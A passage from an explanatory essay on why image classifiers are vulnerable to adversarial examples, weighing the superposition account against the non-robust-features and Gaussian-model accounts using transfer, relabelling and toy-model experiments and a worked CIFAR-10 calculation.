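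Stevinson and colleagues' result on transfer is more informative. As separately trained networks arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, trained on four sets of photographs. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. The Gaussian model supports the claim that it isn't necessary, because the model's Bayes classifier is fragile even though it has no compressed layer.

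The relabelling experiment is hard for the superposition account to explain. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks activate interfering combinations of individually useful circuits, so a new network can learn from them. But if the interfering features have nothing to do with cats, learning to associate them with the label "cat" shouldn't help a network recognise unaltered cats. If they tend to occur with cats, they are weak evidence for cats, and the explanation becomes much the same as that of Ilyas and colleagues.

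Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the two accounts. He used the same small networks as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but made 30 features large (up to 6) and 70 small (up to 0.2). The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four levels of rarity he tested. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of those levels. He argues that adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store.

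Soft thresholding predicts this behaviour, but the design makes it almost unavoidable. The adversary's budget is 10% of the average length of an input, which the large features determine. That is about 1, five times the largest value a small feature can take. The networks also reconstruct their inputs rather than classifying them, so "non-robust" here just means small. Elimadi presents the result as a finding about toy models that still needs testing in real networks.

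Giving a network more dimensions while keeping its features the same could distinguish the accounts. Superposition predicts that the network would become more robust, while the Gaussian model predicts no change. In the experiments by Richardson and Weiss described earlier, wider networks weren't more robust. That is slight evidence against superposition, but a wider network may also store more features, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of adding dimensions.

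### How images differ from the model

In the Gaussian model, each input is a separate feature with independent noise. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are correlated, so images vary a lot in smooth patterns and little in fine-grained ones. A fine-grained pattern can therefore predict the class well even though it is small, and a small perturbation can reverse it, as with the quiet feature in the earlier two-feature example.

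A feature can be weak in two senses. Its mean can be small compared with its noise, which makes it a poor predictor alone, or small compared with the adversary's budget, which makes it vulnerable to attack. The features in the running example are weak in both senses. Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature requires only the second, so their experiments don't show that the features are individually poor predictors.

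They also don't show how many features there are, because a network learns its own features from the pixels. An attack that changes every pixel by a small amount ε can move a learned feature f by about ε‖∇f‖₁, where ∇f lists how strongly f responds to each pixel. Even a single feature can therefore move a long way if it combines many pixels.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose a network adds them up with weights of ±1/√3,072, and each value has independent noise of standard deviation 0.25. The noise in the sum also has standard deviation 0.25, so if the sum's mean is 0.75, its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. An attack that changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 can move the sum by √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7, which is more than enough to reverse the sign of its mean. We could describe this classifier as using one strong, fragile feature or 3,072 pixel values that are each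 about 52% accurate. The relabelling experiment would succeed under either description, so it can't be used to determine whether a network's own features are many and weak or few and strong.
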